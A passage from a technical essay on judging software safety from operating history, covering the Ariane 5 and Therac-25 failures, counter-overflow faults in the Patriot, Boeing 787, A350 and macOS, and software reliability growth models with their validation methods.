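An assessor could have rejected the Ariane 4 record simply because it was too short. Schäbe and Braband assume that the unit worked in all 116 Ariane 4 missions and that each lasted an hour. This overstates the record available in 1996, because the missions continued until 2003. At 95% confidence, 116 failure-free hours support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 2.6 per 100 hours. A SIL 1 claim needs about 2,600 times as many hours. The alignment function ran for only about 40 seconds of each flight, or 77 minutes in all.

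Guidance runs continuously, so the hourly measure applies. The record would look better if the assessor counted each flight as a separate demand. The 116 successes would then support a claim of at most one failure in 39 flights, which falls within the SIL 1 band for functions that act on demand.

A much longer record wouldn't have helped either, because no Ariane 4 flight had followed Ariane 5's trajectory. In Bishop and Povyakalo's bound, the new trajectory was a class with no past demands that made up 100% of the new use, so the record put no limit on the failure rate.

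### The dispute over contracts

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called the accident a "reuse specification error". They wanted every reusable routine to have a contract in its code stating which inputs it accepts and what it guarantees in return. The limit on horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a document but not in the code. They proposed a one-line precondition limiting horizontal bias to a stated maximum. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because a competent quality team would have checked before the flight that every call met the precondition. The software consultant Tom DeMarco agreed, and wrote that almost no other defence would have been likely to catch the problem.

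Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, pointed out that their example would not have worked. It checks an integer, but the overflow happened while the program was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the program would have failed before reaching the check. The example also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would overflow too. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they show that people can also make errors when writing contracts.

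His more serious objection is that reviewers needed the trajectory, which the unit's specification deliberately omitted, to work out how large the horizontal bias could become. He thought testing the whole system with realistic flight data would have found the fault without any contract.

Meyer replied that the article had never presented contracts as the only method that could have found the flaw, because people can usually think of many after the event. The Board's findings partly support both sides. It wanted suppliers to declare the operating limits of every mission-critical device, which is close to a contract, and it also wanted complete system tests. A test can reveal a problem nobody suspected, but the developers here already had horizontal bias on their list of risky variables, so somebody could have written the contract. Either method would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory, so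 leaving it out of the specification seems a more basic mistake than omitting a line of code.

### The Therac-25 and its predecessors

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made it. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the machine's history from lawsuits and government files.

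AECL and the French company CGR had built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a minicomputer to older machines. The computer only made these machines more convenient to use. They could work without it, and they kept their hardware safety circuits. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks, so safety depended much more on the software. AECL adapted that software from the Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20 for the electron mode. Its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 used Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

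A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. Electron treatment used a set of magnets that spread the beam. X-ray treatment used a target and a filter that absorbed much of the output, so it needed about 100 times the beam current. A third position held a mirror that let the operator line up the patient with ordinary light. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a concentrated beam.

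A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Six patients received far more.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose in rads | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Never established |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | AECL suspected a switch; probably software |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Never established |
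| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Editing fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Editing fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Counter overflow |

Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses. The second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to his.

In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the command line. Meanwhile, the software was setting the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. It set them in several steps but checked for edits only during the first. If she finished editing within the 8 seconds, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and, because the radiation had overwhelmed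 the detectors, a dose far below the prescribed one. She was used to harmless stoppages, so the first time it happened she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

The second fault involved a one-byte variable. While the machine waited for set-up to finish, the program repeatedly ran a test that added 1 to this variable. If the variable was not zero, another routine checked the turntable's position. A byte can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. In Yakima in 1987, the operator pressed "set" when the variable was zero, and the beam came on with the mirror in place. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed non-zero value on each pass.

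### Software failures recorded as blown fuses

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same editing fault. Whenever a new class of students used the machine, it blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week, and then the problem disappeared for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain editing sequences coincided with blown fuses, and that the Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25. But the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on when the fault occurred.

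The Therac-20's injury-free record therefore belonged to the software and those circuits together. Suppose the software gives a dangerous command in a fraction *q* of treatments, and the interlock independently misses a fraction *h* of those commands. Accidents then occur in a fraction *qh* of treatments. If *n* treatments pass without an accident, the 95% bound is

$$qh \le \frac{3}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \le \frac{3}{nh}$$

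Suppose a machine has given 100,000 treatments without an accident, and its interlock misses one dangerous command in 1,000. The software could still be giving a dangerous command in as many as 3% of treatments, and without the interlock each of those commands would cause an overdose. An assessor who forgot the interlock would put the upper limit on dangerous commands at 3 in 100,000 treatments.

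The better the interlock, the less an accident-free record shows about the software behind it. Ariane 4's trajectory acted like a perfect interlock for the faulty conversion, so *h* was zero and no number of flights could put a limit on *q*. With a real interlock, a supplier can avoid this problem by counting how often it acts. In Chicago, for example, each blown fuse was evidence of a failure.

Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because it has been used extensively, and suggest that a clean rewrite may often be safer. A rewrite would probably have removed these two faults, but could have added others. Their advice to keep the hardware interlocks is easier to defend, because an interlock can work even if nobody knows which fault remains. After the Hamilton accident in 1985, an independent consultant and the Canadian regulator asked for a separate device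 to check the turntable's position. AECL didn't announce one until February 1987, after the sixth overdose.

### AECL's confidence in past use

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, apparently counting only hardware failures. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later asked for a software test plan, AECL replied that it had no single plan because it had tested and exercised the hardware and software over many years. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when questioned, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would support a claim of only about one failure in 900 hours.

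AECL also cited the lack of known accidents to dismiss new reports, and each injury it dismissed was then left out of the record it relied on. In February 1986 it told the Yakima hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused its patient's injury, partly because there had apparently been no similar cases, although AECL had already investigated the Hamilton overdose. It had also claimed that its changes after Hamilton made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, which helped to persuade the Yakima staff that the machine was not to blame.

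Even if the record had been true, it would have been too short to support SIL 1, which needs 300,000 hours. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments by the day before the first overdose, and they count each treatment as one hour. But their estimate assumes 20 patients a day, so with an eight-hour day the total is closer to 20,000 hours.

Per treatment, the same record supports a claim of at most one overdose in about 17,000. That sounds reassuring, but 11 machines treating 20 patients a day would give that many treatments in 76 working days. The six known overdoses came at about that rate, roughly one every 70 working days. The usage figures are guesses, so the close match is partly luck, but a clean record of this size was not evidence that overdoses would be rare enough.

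After the accidents, AECL commissioned a new safety analysis, which gave software events a single generic failure rate, justified by the "historical performance" of the Therac-25 software. Leveson and Turner compare using a single rate to giving every kind of failure in a car the same rate.

### Questions about the old system

An assessor could have asked about each fault without knowing that it existed, because the questions concern the old system.

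| Question | Answer available beforehand | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| What kept each unprotected variable within its limits? | For horizontal bias, Ariane 4's slower build-up of horizontal velocity | Overflow in the conversion |
| Why does each function run when it does, and does the reason still apply? | To allow a quick restart of the countdown, which Ariane 5 didn't need | Alignment during flight |
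| What kind of failure was the backup meant to handle? | Random hardware failure | Both units shutting down together |
| What stopped wrong commands from doing harm, and how often did it act? | The Therac-20's protective circuits, which tripped several times a week with new students | Editing fault |
| Which safety checks did hardware make that software now makes alone? | Several, including checks on the turntable | Check skipped on every 256th pass |

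Asking the last question would not by itself have revealed the overflow, but it would have shown that the software check needed its own test. An engineer could have found the gap by leaving the turntable in the wrong position for 256 passes. An assessor also has to confirm that any remaining interlock is independent of the software. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups still in use.

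Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force rule that requires some of this information. Companies that build space systems for the Air Force must give users a report on each system's hazards, operating limits and past accidents, including accidents in other systems with similar hardware. Leveson and Turner suggest that governments might require something similar from commercial manufacturers. For reused software, the rule would also have to cover other systems that share the code. A rule that covered only similar hardware might have missed the evidence of the editing fault, which was in the Therac-20's blown fuses, because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in the hardware that mattered most.

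## Faults that appear only after long running or on certain dates

The one-byte variable in the Therac-25 returned to zero on every 256th pass. Counters that measure the time since the last restart can take months to overflow. The fault has no effect until the overflow, when it almost certainly causes a failure, often in every unit that started at the same time. Memory that slowly fills up, rounding errors that accumulate and certain calendar dates can also trigger failures that years of ordinary use never revealed.

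### Hour 5,965

Suppose a device counts hundredths of a second since start-up in a signed 32-bit integer, which cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1. The counter overflows after

$$\frac{2^{31}}{100} \approx 21{,}474{,}836 \text{ seconds} \approx 5{,}965 \text{ hours} \approx 248.55 \text{ days}$$

A supplier has 10,000 of these devices in service, and customers restart each one weekly, so none runs for more than 168 hours at a time. Their operating record therefore contains no evidence about hour 5,965. In a year the devices log 87.6 million hours without a failure, which seems to support a claim of at most 3.4 failures per 100 million hours at 95% confidence, well within the SIL 3 band. But a customer who leaves a device running will have a failure every 5,965 hours, about 4,900 times as often as the claim allows.

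The claim does not hold because it depends on a constant failure rate, and the real rate is zero until the threshold is reached. Operating history from ten million devices restarted weekly would be no better as evidence.

The threshold depends on the size of the counter and the length of each tick.

| Counter | Time to overflow | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, milliseconds | 49.7 days | Los Angeles air-traffic radio, 2004; Apple's macOS, 2026 |
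| Signed 32-bit, hundredths of a second | 248.55 days | Boeing 787, probably |
| 32-bit, hundredths of a second | 497 days | Some network equipment |
| 10-bit, weeks | 19.6 years | GPS receivers |
| Signed 32-bit, seconds since 1970 | 68 years | Unix systems, on 19 January 2038 |

The Extreme Networks support note *DFE Reboots after 497 Days of Uptime, with f/w prior to 5.12.02*, posted by FAQ_User, describes network equipment that restarts when a counter overflows after 497 days of continuous running. The restart sets the counter back to zero, so the next overflow is another 497 days away. An operator who attributes the restart to a brief power cut won't record it as a failure.

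### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (General Accounting Office [GAO], 1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The Patriot's computer counted the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where the radar should next look for a missile, it had to convert this count to a number with a fractional part, using only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Cutting one tenth off at 24 bits loses about a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth of a second counted, which matches the errors in GAO's figures.

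| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looks (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, the error was large enough that the Patriot's radar looked in the wrong place. The designers had expected the system to move around Europe and run for only a few hours at each site, so the error would have had little time to grow. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions, and the one at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

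Unlike an overflow, this fault could be measured before it caused a failure. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the area the radar searched had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, and the system would lose a Scud at 50%, so one multiplication gives a limit of 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials didn't do this calculation and assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time.

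The Army corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents that put its arrival in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Restarting the system took only 60 to 90 seconds, so telling users to restart it every eight hours would probably have kept the radar on target.

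### Aircraft that need restarting

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2015) warned that a software counter in the Boeing 787's generator control units overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units started at the same time, they all enter this mode together, and the aircraft loses all AC power, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA doesn't give the size of the counter, but James Albright, a pilot who writes about aviation, shows that a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second would overflow after the same time.

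Having four units offers no protection here, because they share the same fault and start time. Starting them on different days would at least make them fail at different times.

Boeing found this fault in laboratory testing, but airlines found the one in the Airbus A350 in service, according to *AD 2017-0129R1* (2018), a directive from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. After 149 hours of continuous power, some of the aircraft's electronic systems could lose contact with its data network. Operators reported effects ranging from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of a function. An aircraft can easily stay powered for 149 hours, or about six days, which may be why the A350 fault appeared in service. The directive mentions an internal timer but does not give its size. A 32-bit counter running at 8,000 ticks a second would overflow after 149 hours, but this is only a guess at the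 cause.

In October 2017 the same agency issued a directive on timer resets for the larger A380, prompted by events on "an Airbus aeroplane" (EASA, *AD 2017-0209R1*, 2019). A time limit in one product is a good reason to check others from the same manufacturer.

The 787 has a second limit, of 51 days, according to Slashdot's *Boeing 787s Must Be Turned Off and On Every 51 Days*. If left on longer, the aircraft can stop checking whether the data on its network are out of date, without warning. Operators could miss this failure because the displays might still show plausible numbers.

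### Macs that rarely ran for long enough

Ryan and Evan's *We Found a Ticking Time Bomb in macOS TCP Networking* describes a 2026 case at Photon, a messaging company that runs a fleet of Macs around the clock. On 30 March, 49.7 days after their last restart, several of the Macs stopped opening new network connections. They looked healthy because existing connections still worked and the machines still answered a basic test of whether they were reachable. Frequent updates kept most computers from reaching 49.7 days without a restart.

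The operating system's core counts milliseconds since start-up in a 32-bit counter. A safeguard in the code accepts a new time only if it is later than the old one. When the counter returned to zero, every new time was earlier than the old one, so the safeguard rejected them all and the network clock stopped. A Mac normally releases a closed connection after 30 seconds, but with the clock stopped, it never released them.

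Two more of Photon's machines were due to reach the threshold on 1 April. Ryan and Evan wrote a script that opened and closed about 15 connections every two seconds as the machines passed it. Before the threshold, the number of closed connections waiting for release levelled off at about 200. After it, the number kept rising, and nine and a half hours later the two machines had 4,888 and 8,217 waiting.

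How soon this causes trouble depends on how busy the Mac is, as with any resource leak. A Mac typically has 16,384 ports for outgoing connections. If each closed connection keeps its port, a program that opens a connection every second uses them all in about four and a half hours, while one that opens a connection every minute takes about 11 days.

TidBITS's *Why the macOS “49-Day” Networking Bug Probably Won’t Affect You* points out that most Macs restart for updates well before day 49. A reader commented there that one gap between macOS 26 releases lasted eight and a half weeks, while the others were under seven weeks. Anyone who installed each update promptly could therefore have reached day 49 only once.

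Accounts differ on the fault's age. heise online's *Kernel Bug* reports Photon's claim that it dates from 2019. TidBITS thinks it arrived with macOS 26, which fits its readers' reports of running older versions for much longer without trouble. greenmini.host's *macOS Tahoe networking bug after 49 days uptime* says Apple fixed it in version 26.4, although TidBITS was still expecting a fix after that version came out.

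### Faults tied to the calendar

GPS satellites broadcast the week number in 10 bits, so it returns to zero every 1,024 weeks. Ryan and Evan note that some receivers then report the wrong date. The count began in January 1980, so it returned to zero in August 1999 and April 2019. A receiver introduced in 2000 could have had a perfect record across millions of units until 2018 without ever being in use when the count returned to zero. Restarting the receiver doesn't help, because the satellites still send the same week number. Customers also can't arrange for their units to reach the date at different times.

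Crossing the International Date Line can have a similar effect. Albright quotes accounts of F-22 fighters whose computers crashed there in February 2007, during the aircraft's first deployment to Japan. The pilots lost navigation and communications, could not restart the systems in flight, and followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. The usual explanation is that the software couldn't handle time jumping by a day, but according to one of those accounts, the Air Force had not confirmed this.

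### Finding the fault before it causes a failure

The method that takes the least work is to list every counter, with its size, the length of its tick, the event that resets it and what the code does when it overflows. A counter with *b* bits and ticks of length *d* overflows after 2ᵇ × *d*. If it would overflow during the longest intended run or, for a calendar counter, during the product's service life, the developer has to correct the code or show that it handles the overflow safely.

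The list has to cover the operating system, because the faulty counter on Photon's Macs was in Apple's operating system. It should also include logs and tables that can fill up, such as the error log in Ladkin's sensor, and every place where the code converts or adds up times. A list of counters alone would have missed the Patriot's fault, because nothing overflowed. The buyer of a black-box product has to get this list from the supplier.

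Testers can set a counter to just below its limit and see the overflow within minutes instead of waiting 248 days. They could have reproduced the Patriot's error by setting its clock to 100 hours, since the error depended only on the clock's value. A supplier can also ship devices whose counters always start a few minutes short of their limit, so that every restart is followed by an overflow and ordinary operating history includes thousands of overflows. Presetting counters doesn't reveal leaks, which depend on the work the software has done.

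To find leaks, somebody has to run the software for as long as the customer will, under a realistic load. Ryan and Evan ask who would run a test for 50 days. A supplier can, because one test unit is enough to find a fault that affects every unit. If that unit is kept running longer than any customer's, it should fail first and give warning. Photon got such a warning by accident, when the failures on 30 March gave it two days to prepare for the next ones. The US Army ran an endurance test on the Patriot after Dhahran.

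Operating records should include the longest unbroken run as well as the total hours, and preferably the number of runs that reached each length. Suppose customers forgot to restart 20 of the 10,000 devices, and each of the 20 ran for 300 days without failing. These runs add up to 144,000 hours, less than 0.2% of the total, but they are the only evidence about hour 5,965. They rule out an overflow that stops every device at that hour. If a fault affects only some runs, 20 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that no more than about 14% of runs would fail by then. An assessor can limit the claim to the run lengths that the record covers, but customers must then restart each device before its run exceeds the longest of them.

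### When somebody misses a restart

On 14 September 2004, controllers at Palmdale, near Los Angeles, lost radio contact with high-altitude flights. *Human Errors Silenced Airports*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the radio system shut itself down after running for 49.7 days, and that a technician had missed the restart that the FAA required every 30 days. The backup also failed, because somebody had configured it incorrectly. The outage lasted more than three hours, and the FAA investigated five cases in which aircraft came too close to each other.

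The radio system dated from the mid-1990s, but the fault came with new computers about a year before the outage. A union official blamed a clock in the computers' Microsoft software. *Did a 16-bit counter overflow shut down Comair?* (Nice, 2004), a mailing-list post, quotes a magazine article that instead describes a millisecond timer in the radio system's control unit. The FAA had known about the problem for more than a year but had corrected it at only one of its 21 centres. After the outage, it planned to correct the other 20 within a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Probe Radio Failure*.

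An FAA spokesman still called the radio system "nearly perfect". The system's good record depended on technicians remembering to restart it, much as the Therac-20's depended on protective circuits. In *Technicians’ Union Blames FAA and Known Software Problems for Air Traffic Delays* (2013), the technicians' union, PASS, compared the restarts to pumping air into a flat tyre without repairing the hole.

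The schedule also made no allowance for a missed restart. Restarts were due every 30 days, so missing one meant that the system would run to day 60, well past its limit. The FAA set a safer interval for the 787 in 2015, when it ordered operators to switch off the power at least every 120 days. An operator who misses one restart reaches day 240, still eight days short of the overflow. The A350's restart interval is the full 149 hours, so even a slightly late restart exceeds the limit.

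A system can survive one missed restart only if the interval between restarts is at most half the threshold, which for the radio system means 24 days. Suppose technicians miss one restart in 1,000, at random. With a 30-day schedule, one of the 21 centres would lose its radio about every four years. With a 24-day schedule, a centre would lose its radio only after two misses in a row, which would happen about once in 3,000 years. But misses are not random. The union said that the technician at Palmdale had no training in the procedure, and an untrained technician may well miss the next restart too. An automatic warning is therefore safer than a shorter interval alone, and after the outage the FAA planned to add one.

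Scheduled restarts are a reasonable temporary measure if somebody knows the threshold and the system can safely be turned off. The FAA relied on them for the 787 for about three and a half years, until its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software. For the A350, EASA lets operators either update the software or continue the restarts indefinitely. The 787's failure would have been worse, but an A350 that stays powered needs about 59 restarts a year, compared with three for a 787, so there are more chances to miss one.

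## Predicting reliability when failures have occurred and been fixed

Most long operating records contain failures, and developers usually correct the fault behind each one. A correction changes the software, so its earlier failure rate no longer holds, and formulas that assume a constant rate apply only to the hours since the last correction. A reliability growth model instead uses the whole record, fitting a trend to the times between successive failures and extending it into the future.

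According to Littlewood, predicting reliability from failures that have been fixed appeals to developers because many projects have little or no time to test the finished version in realistic use, but have plenty of failure data from debugging. Researchers have built models for this since the early 1970s (Lyu, 2002, *Software Reliability Theory*). One of the first, by Jelinski and Moranda, is still the easiest to follow.

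### The Jelinski–Moranda model

Suppose a program starts with *N* faults. Each one causes failures at the same rate *φ*, independently of the others, and the developers remove it perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. Before the *i*th failure, *N* − *i* + 1 faults remain, so the failure rate is

$$L_i = \varphi\,(N - i + 1)$$

The rate drops by *φ* at every correction and reaches zero after the *N*th.

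Nobody knows *N* or *φ*, so the developers estimate both from the record. Suppose the program runs for 100 hours before its first failure, and the next four gaps between failures are 120, 150, 200 and 300 hours. For any given *N*, the value of *φ* that fits *n* gaps *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on best is

$$\varphi = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (N - i + 1)\,t_i}$$

If *N* is 6, the sum is 6 × 100 + 5 × 120 + 4 × 150 + 3 × 200 + 2 × 300 = 3,000. Each fault then causes 5/3,000 failures an hour, or one every 600 hours. The developers repeat this for other values of *N* and find which value, with its failure rate, makes the observed gaps most probable. Six faults fit best, so one fault should be left, and the program should run for another 600 hours on average before it fails.

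Other values fit almost as well, though.

| Faults at the start | Faults left | Likelihood relative to the best fit | Mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 92% | The program never fails again |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 600 hours |
| 9 | 4 | 92% | 280 hours |
| Too many for corrections to matter | Nearly all | 68% | 174 hours |

Five failures give little basis for distinguishing a perfect program from one with four faults left. A single gap can also change the estimate greatly. If the last gap had been 200 hours instead of 300, the best estimate would have been three faults left and 289 hours to the next failure. On real failure data, some of this model's predictions have been extremely poor.

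### What the later models change

The Goel–Okumoto model also gives every fault the same rate, but it treats the number of faults as random and lets the failure rate fall smoothly with running time. The expected number of failures by hour *t* is

$$m(t) = a\,(1 - e^{-bt})$$

where *a* is the expected number of faults and *b* is the rate at which each one shows itself. Because the model works with counts, developers can use it even if they know only how many failures occurred each week. Fitted to the same five failures, it estimates about 43 faults at the start and a current rate of one failure in 185 hours. That is less than a third of the 600 hours from the Jelinski–Moranda model, with the same data and much the same assumptions.

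The Musa–Okumoto model drops the assumption that all faults are equal. The failure rate falls by a fixed proportion with each expected failure, so early corrections help more than later ones:

$$m(t) = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln(1 + L_0\,\theta\,t)$$

Here *L*₀ is the initial failure rate and *θ* sets how quickly it falls. *Software Reliability and Safety* (Tian, 2005), a set of lecture notes, relates this to a simpler model in which each correction multiplies the rate by the same factor. If a program fails 100 times in 10,000 hours and each correction cuts the rate by 10%, the first correction prevents ten failures per 10,000 hours and the twentieth about 1.4. For the five failures above, the Musa–Okumoto model gives 187 hours, almost the same as Goel–Okumoto, but it puts no limit on how many failures are still to come.

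Both the Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto models assume that every correction works. Tian gives a version of the first that relaxes this:

$$L_i = \varphi\,\bigl(N - p\,(i - 1)\bigr)$$

With *p* = 1 this is the original model, and with *p* = 0.8 only four corrections in five remove a fault. (Tian labels *p* the probability of imperfect debugging, but the formula makes sense only if it is the probability that a correction works.)

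A correction can also add a new fault. The Littlewood–Verrall model allows for this by treating the failure rate after each correction as a random draw from a gamma distribution. The distribution shifts so that later rates tend to be lower, but any single draw can be higher than the one before. This describes the developers' position better, since they expect a correction to help but can't be sure it did.

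### Checking predictions against later failures

A model can fit old failures well and still predict new ones badly. In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) warned that different models can produce very different predictions from the same failure record. They gave users a way to find out which predictions to trust for a particular program, rather than trying to identify the best model in general. Users compare each prediction with the failure that followed it.

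Before each failure, the developers fit the model to the earlier gaps only. The fitted model gives the probability, *F*(*t*), that the next failure will occur within *t* hours. When the failure occurs, they put the actual time into *F* to get a probability *u*. Suppose the Jelinski–Moranda model predicts a mean of 600 hours and the failure comes after 200. Then *u* = 1 − e^(−200/600), or 0.28, so the predicted chance of a failure within 200 hours was 28%.

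If the predictions are good, the values of *u* will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The u-plot shows the fraction of values below each level, so good predictions produce a line close to the diagonal. If half of the values are below 0.2, failures are coming sooner than the model predicts. The model is then too optimistic, and its line rises above the diagonal.

The plot needs a fair number of failures. With ten predictions, the line of a good model departs from the diagonal by more than 0.4 about one time in 20. With 100 predictions, that distance falls to 0.13. A model that is too optimistic early in the record and too pessimistic later can also produce a straight line, because the errors cancel.

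Prequential likelihood compares two models more directly. For each failure time, the developers calculate the probability density that each model gave it in advance. They multiply each model's densities as failures accumulate, then divide the first model's product by the second's. If the ratio keeps growing, the first model is predicting better.

If the sixth failure in the five-failure example came after another 200 hours, the Goel–Okumoto model would have given that time about 1.5 times the density that the Jelinski–Moranda model did. If it came after another 1,000 hours instead, the ratio would be about 10 to 1 in favour of Jelinski–Moranda. One failure proves little, but a consistent advantage over dozens of failures is hard to explain by luck. Because each model makes its prediction before the outcome is known, extra parameters that only help it fit old data don't improve its score.

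A biased model may still be usable if its predictions are recalibrated. Brocklehurst and Littlewood (1992), in *New ways to get accurate reliability measures*, did this with the u-plot, and compared models by the ratio of their likelihoods. Recalibration replaces the model's probability *F*(*t*) with *G*(*F*(*t*)), where *G* is the line on the u-plot. If half of the earlier values of *u* were below 0.2, the new median is the time by which the model gives a 20% probability of failure. For a predicted mean of 600 hours, this moves the median from 416 hours to 134.

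*Tools for the Analysis of the Accuracy of Software Reliability Predictions* (Littlewood, Abdel Ghaly and Chan, 1986) had already described using a model's past errors to correct its predictions in this way. The correction works only while the bias stays the same. If developers change how they fix faults, or customers change how they use the program, the recalibrated model can become biased too, so its predictions also need testing against later failures.

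### No best model

Littlewood concluded from these comparisons that no model is accurate in all circumstances, and that nobody can choose the right one for a given program before seeing how it performs on that program. He thought the tests had largely overcome this difficulty, because developers could run many models side by side and gradually learn which predictions, if any, to trust.

Discussions from 2025 are less confident. The Shape of Code blog post *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) criticizes the early papers for typically proposing a new model and then checking how well it fitted a small set of data. It also questions whether faults found in testing have much to do with the failures customers experience. Managers want testers to find as many faults as possible at the lowest cost, and probably care less about whether the tests imitate how customers use the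 software.

Littlewood agrees that predictions from test data work only if the tests are statistically representative of later use. He says that industrial projects have run such tests and have checked their predictions against later operation. The objection that the data may not represent later use is weaker for operating history, because the failures occurred while customers were using the software.

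In February 2025, members of a system safety mailing list discussed *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*. One participant wanted to see predictions plotted beside later outcomes and found two such plots in a 1995 handbook chapter. In these plots, fault discovery in the program appeared not to have settled down enough for predictions to be at all accurate. A respondent recommended u-plots and prequential likelihood, both introduced nearly forty years earlier, as the two main tools.

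The same tests work for machine-learning predictions, as long as the model gives a probability for each possible failure time and not just a single estimate. The tester has to train the model only on failures that came before the one it predicts. The common practice of shuffling the data before splitting them into training and test sets would let the model learn from later failures, which developers won't have when they make real predictions.

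### Adams's study of IBM faults

The assumption that all faults are equal is badly wrong for at least one large set of products. In a study whose figures Littlewood reproduces, Adams sorted the faults in nine IBM products into eight classes by the average time each fault would take to cause a failure. The longest time was about 3,000 times the shortest. The table gives the figures for the first product. The last column is calculated by dividing each class's share of the faults by its average time, then scaling the results to add up to 100%.

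| Average time to cause a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Correcting the 63% of faults in the two rarest classes would remove only 2.4% of the product's failures, while correcting the 1.9% in the two most frequent classes would remove about two-thirds. The other eight products had a similar pattern.

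Adams concluded that most of the benefit comes from removing a few frequently triggered faults early in a product's life. He thought that once a product had some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer should usually wait for a problem to occur before installing a correction, because corrections can introduce new faults.

That advice is less suitable for safety functions, where a single failure can be unacceptable. A fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on one machine will cause about two failures a year across 10,000 machines. Adams also classified faults by how often they cause failures, not by how much harm those failures do.

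His figures also show why the Jelinski–Moranda model tends to be optimistic. Frequently triggered faults usually cause failures first, so early corrections help a great deal. Because the model treats all faults as equally likely to cause failures, it assumes later corrections help just as much, although by then the developers are mostly removing faults that hardly ever caused failures.

### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

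In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield instead calculate how high the failure rate could be after a given amount of use. This requires an estimate of the initial number of faults, but no failure data.

A fault that causes failures at a rate of *λ* an hour has a chance of e^(−*λT*) of getting through *T* hours without being triggered. If it is triggered, the developers remove it, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* hours is

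$$\lambda\, e^{-\lambda T}$$

A frequently triggered fault will probably have gone by then, and a rarely triggered one contributes little even if it survives. The worst case lies between them, at *λ* = 1/*T*, where the contribution is 1/(*eT*), with *e* ≈ 2.718. For *N* faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

$$L \le \frac{N}{eT}$$

A program that starts with 20 faults and runs for 100,000 hours has an expected failure rate of at most 20/(2.718 × 100,000), or about 7 in 100,000 per hour. That is one failure in 13,600 hours, which does not meet SIL 1. With 20 faults, the bound would reach the SIL 1 limit after about 736,000 hours.

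With half a million operating hours, the bound for Ladkin's temperature sensor meets SIL 1 only if version 1.4 started with at most 13 faults. The supplier would need separate evidence for that number, for example from the size of the program and typical numbers of faults per line of code. If the estimate is half the true number, the bound will be too low by the same factor.

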